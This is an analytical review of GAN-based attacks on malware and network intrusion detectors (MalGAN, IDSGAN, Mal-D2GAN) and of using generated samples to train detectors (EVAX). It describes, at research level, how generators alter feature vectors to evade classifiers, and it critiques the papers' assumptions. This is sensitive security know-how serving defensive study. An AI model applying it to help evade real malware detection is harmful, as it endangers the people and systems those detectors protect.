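Hu and Tan (2017) introduced MalGAN, the best-known GAN attack on malware detectors, in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. They collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and described each by 160 binary features that record whether the program calls particular system functions. The attack may add calls to new functions but never remove existing ones, because removing a function could break the program.

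The generator takes a malware vector m and ten random numbers, and returns a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. Values above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. The altered vector has a 1 wherever the original or the rounded output has one. For example, m = (1, 0, 1, 0) and an output of (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4) give (1, 1, 1, 0), so the attack adds the second feature.

Rounding has no useful gradient, so during training the generator uses the larger of the two unrounded values for each feature, here (1, 0.9, 1, 0.4). The gradient then reaches only the second and fourth features, the ones the attack is allowed to change. Each round of training has four steps:

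1. Alter a batch of malware vectors with the generator, and take a batch of benign ones.
2. Ask the target detector to label all of them.
3. Train a surrogate neural network to reproduce those labels.
4. Adjust the generator to lower the surrogate's malware probability for the altered vectors.

MalGAN belongs to all three of Dasgupta and Collins's families. It perturbs a valid input, uses a generator to compute the change, and relies on transfer from a surrogate to the target. The surrogate also takes the place of the usual discriminator. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation, published a year later, trains its surrogate in much the same way.

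Unlike AdvGAN, MalGAN has no penalty for large changes. Nothing in the generator's loss stops it from switching on all 160 features.

### Detection rates before and after the attack

The table gives the percentage of test malware that each detector caught. In the first pair of results, MalGAN and the detector learned from the same programs. In the second pair, they learned from separate sets of programs from the same website.

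| Detector | Shared data, before | Shared data, after | Separate data, before | Separate data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38 | 0.19 | 94.95 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 92.27 | 0.00 | 91.81 | 0.01 |
| Decision tree | 93.98 | 0.16 | 91.97 | 2.11 |
| Support vector machine | 93.13 | 0.00 | 92.78 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 94.89 | 0.00 | 94.40 | 0.00 |
| Vote of all five | 95.64 | 0.00 | 94.45 | 0.00 |

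Hu and Tan suggest that the tree-based detectors did slightly better because a neural network surrogate can't copy them as closely.

An older attack, which adds one feature at a time using a surrogate's gradient, barely worked on the random forest. The forest still caught 91% of the altered test malware, and 90% after Hu and Tan retrained the surrogate on the attack's samples. They attribute MalGAN's success to the generator's ability to make more complex changes. But much of the gap between the two attacks may exist because the older one stops changing a program once it is classified as benign, while the generator can keep adding features to lower the malware probability further.

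Hu and Tan also tested whether retraining would protect the random forest. After training on MalGAN's samples, the forest detected all of them. They then retrained MalGAN against the new forest, and detection fell back to zero within one pass through the data. The same thing happened in all ten rounds of retraining.

They conclude that machine-learning detectors can hardly work under these conditions. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a test in which the attacker always has access to the latest detector. The results also cover only malware, so they don't show whether the retrained forest flagged more benign programs.

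### What MalGAN assumes

Hu and Tan assume that MalGAN's attacker knows which 160 features the detector uses. They argue that an attacker could find these out by probing the detector, but they didn't test this. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), a later version called Improved MalGAN drops the assumption by using separate feature lists for the attack and the detector.

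The test with separate training data is only slightly more realistic than the one with shared data. Hu and Tan expect real performance to fall between the two results, because attackers and antivirus companies both collect programs from public sources. If a company's programs come from quite different sources, performance could fall outside that range.

The attack also needs a very large number of labels. With shared data, MalGAN trained on about 32,000 malware vectors and took about 40 passes to bring the random forest's detection rate close to zero. If every altered vector needs a new label on each pass, training takes about 1.3 million queries. A real detector reads files rather than feature vectors, so the attacker would also have to build a file for each query.

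MalGAN outputs a list of 160 ones and zeros rather than a file, although *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (Dunmore, 2023) describes it as attacking "via Windows binaries". Adding a feature to the list represents adding a function call to a program, but Hu and Tan didn't test whether any altered program would run.

### Later malware generators

MalGAN was much less successful in a recent test on different data. Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, ran it on 20,000 samples, again with 160 features and shared training data. They also tested their own attack, which brings back something close to an ordinary discriminator by adding a second detector trained to separate benign samples from generated ones. The table shows the percentage of altered test malware that each of five types of detector still caught.

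| Detector | MalGAN, Hu and Tan | MalGAN, Hoang and colleagues | Mal-D2GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.19 | 31.80 | 2.38 |
| Logistic regression | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Decision tree | 0.16 | 6.33 | 0.10 |
| Support vector machine | 0.00 | 5.20 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 0.00 | 37.15 | 0.18 |

A nearest neighbours detector still caught 61% of MalGAN's samples. Retraining MalGAN against updated detectors also worked less well than in 2017. The detectors caught 17% to 87% of its samples, compared with 0% to 15% of Mal-D2GAN's.

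The 2025 test may have stopped MalGAN's training too early. Hoang and colleagues trained for 20 passes, half as many as the original needed, on a much smaller dataset. Mal-D2GAN may therefore learn faster than MalGAN without ending up much stronger. Either way, MalGAN's near-zero detection rates depend on the data and the training.

Other researchers have tried to produce real files, not just feature vectors. *GANG-MAM* (2021) introduced a tool that modifies Android apps to match GAN-made vectors. *MalFox* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used a GAN to choose how to alter programs so that they get past third-party detectors.

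It is unclear how much the GAN itself contributes. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that compared a GAN with a gradient-based attack on detectors that read sequences of function calls. The GAN did better when the attacker could send only a few queries, but the gradient-based attack did better with more.

### Do altered programs still work?

The clearest recent tests of whether altered malware still works are of attacks that don't use a GAN. In *PhantomCall* (2026), 147 of 1,706 altered programs (8.6%) failed a test of whether they still behaved like the originals. Digregorio and colleagues report that their altered programs kept their original behaviour in 89% of cases.

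These failures should lower the reported success rates. Digregorio and colleagues' attack evaded detection up to 99% of the time when they ran the altered programs. If evading detection is independent of still working, about 88% of the programs would do both. Success rates could fall further for GAN attacks that skip such tests, since their training doesn't reward keeping the program working.

Digregorio and colleagues also found that they had to plan for several runs of the malware at once. The same program can behave differently each time it runs, so a change computed to fool the classifier on one recorded sequence of function calls may fail on the next.

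The tests may be too lenient. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of Android malware, says that earlier attacks were incompletely tested and that keeping altered apps functional is "far from being solved". Few of those attacks have public code, so other researchers can't easily check most of them.

### IDSGAN and network traffic

An intrusion detector looks for malicious traffic on a network. *IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) attacked such detectors using NSL-KDD, a standard dataset that describes each connection by 41 features. As in MalGAN, the generator alters malicious records, and a second network learns to copy the target's labels. The target and the attack used different halves of the training data.

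Lin and colleagues tried to keep each attack working by leaving unchanged the features that define it. For denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a machine with traffic, those features were the basic properties of the connection and statistics on the previous two seconds of traffic. The generator could change the rest. In a second test, they also kept 12 more features unchanged. The table shows the percentage of denial-of-service records that each detector caught.

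| Detector | No attack | Defining features fixed | 12 more features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.37 | 0.04 | 25.66 |
| Naive Bayes | 84.94 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Neural network | 82.70 | 1.56 | 48.44 |
| Logistic regression | 79.85 | 1.23 | 34.00 |
| Decision tree | 75.13 | 0.38 | 10.49 |
| Random forest | 73.28 | 1.32 | 25.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.22 | 0.92 | 70.97 |

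The attack's success depends on how many features the generator controls. With the extra features fixed, it hardly affected nearest neighbours, but it still defeated naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Lin and colleagues chose the extra features at random, so the last column doesn't show what a real attacker could achieve.

The IDSGAN paper also reports near-zero detection of two rarer kinds of attack, in which an intruder gains unauthorised access. The detectors had caught only 0.6% to 12.7% of these attacks before IDSGAN altered them, so the detection rate had little room to fall.

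A newer GAN attack did much less damage on the same dataset. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) also held some features fixed and measured the F-score, which fell from 77.8 to 57.3 for the worst-affected detector but only from 77.1 to 76.3 for nearest neighbours. These results aren't directly comparable with IDSGAN's, because the F-score also reflects false alarms and the attack wasn't trained against each detector separately.

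On a second dataset, the paper's text describes a large drop for the decision tree, but its table shows the F-score rising from 57.7 to 63.2. At least some of the altered records were apparently easier to classify than the originals.

### Records that no real traffic could produce

Keeping a few features unchanged doesn't guarantee that the rest of the record makes sense. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that some traffic features are exact functions of others. For example, if a connection sends 5,000 bytes in 10 packets, the average must be 500 bytes per packet. An attack that raises only the average to 600 creates a record that no real connection could produce.

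IDSGAN probably has this problem. Some of the features it changes are statistics on the last 100 connections. Two consecutive records share 99 of those connections, so their statistics can differ only slightly, but IDSGAN alters each record separately. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't apply the method to raw traffic.

Later generators are designed to follow such rules. One is NIDSGAN, which Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, describes as preserving the constraints between features. The attack in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) had to respect eight exact relationships between features, but the paper says that this still doesn't guarantee that a matching sequence of packets exists. Some features also depend on how the victim's machine responds, which the attacker can influence only indirectly.

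Generative models can still help an attacker who works with actual traffic. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack that combines such a model with a search procedure to alter the packets themselves. Soltani and colleagues report that it evaded detection more than 97% of the time, and 50% of the time after a defence was added. The attacker had to know how the detector computes its features and needed training data similar to the victim's traffic.

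### Training detectors on GAN-made samples

A defender can use feature vectors directly, because training a classifier doesn't require the programs behind them. *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) used GAN-made vectors to train a detector for attacks on a computer's processor. Attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown can reveal secret data by exploiting shortcuts that make processors faster. Keeping defences on all the time slows the computer down, so EVAX turns them on only when it detects an attack.

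The detector is a single-layer network that reads 145 measurements of the processor's activity, such as how many instructions it has cancelled. The researchers trained it in three stages:

1. Train a generator to turn random numbers and the name of an attack type into 145 measurements, against a discriminator that learns to recognise real samples with the right label.
2. Check that the measurements rise and fall together as they do in real attacks of that type.
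3. Add the generated samples, both malicious and benign, to the real ones and train a separate detector on all of them.

The discriminator doesn't serve as the detector, because telling real samples from generated ones is a different task from telling attacks from safe programs. The generated samples are also of little use to attackers, because there is no direct way to turn measurements back into attack code.

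Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues compared EVAX with an earlier detector, PerSpectron, on 1.2 million samples from automated attack tools that neither had trained on. PerSpectron's area under the curve, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen safe program, was 0.797, and EVAX's was 0.985.

EVAX's improvement over PerSpectron may not be entirely due to the GAN, because EVAX also uses 39 more measurements. A test on a 16-layer network gives some support for EVAX's training method. The network's accuracy ranged from 57% to 90% with ordinary training and from 95% to 99% with EVAX's.

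EVAX also detected several attacks that the researchers had removed from its training data. For example, it caught 98% of Medusa samples, while PerSpectron caught 38%. But three other attacks, MicroScope, Leaky Buddies and SMotherSpectre, leaked data before EVAX detected them, so the generator hadn't covered everything an attacker might try. When the researchers added these three to the training data, detection reached at least 99%.

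All the tests ran on a simulated processor, where EVAX cut the slowdown caused by one Spectre defence from 74% to 3.46%. This result is hard to reconcile with its false alarm rate. The paper reports about four false alarms per million instructions, with each alarm keeping the defence on for a million instructions. If the false alarms were evenly spread, the defence would almost never turn off. The low slowdown therefore seems possible only if the false alarms came in clusters or the defence stayed on for less time than stated.

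Training on artificial malware can increase false alarms even when the samples don't come from a GAN. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) tested a detector on new malware families with only five training samples each. Rullo made 50 artificial vectors per family by shifting benign vectors towards the malware. Retraining on these vectors for families where the detector had missed samples raised overall detection from 89% to 98%. But it also raised the share of benign programs wrongly flagged from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family.

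Rullo also retrained the detector on altered programs from 11 published attacks, none of which used GANs. For most families, detection improved about as much as with the artificial vectors, but for three families the detector wrongly flagged more than 10% of benign programs. Making the altered programs took about 11 hours per family, even without checking whether they still worked, compared with about six minutes for the vectors.
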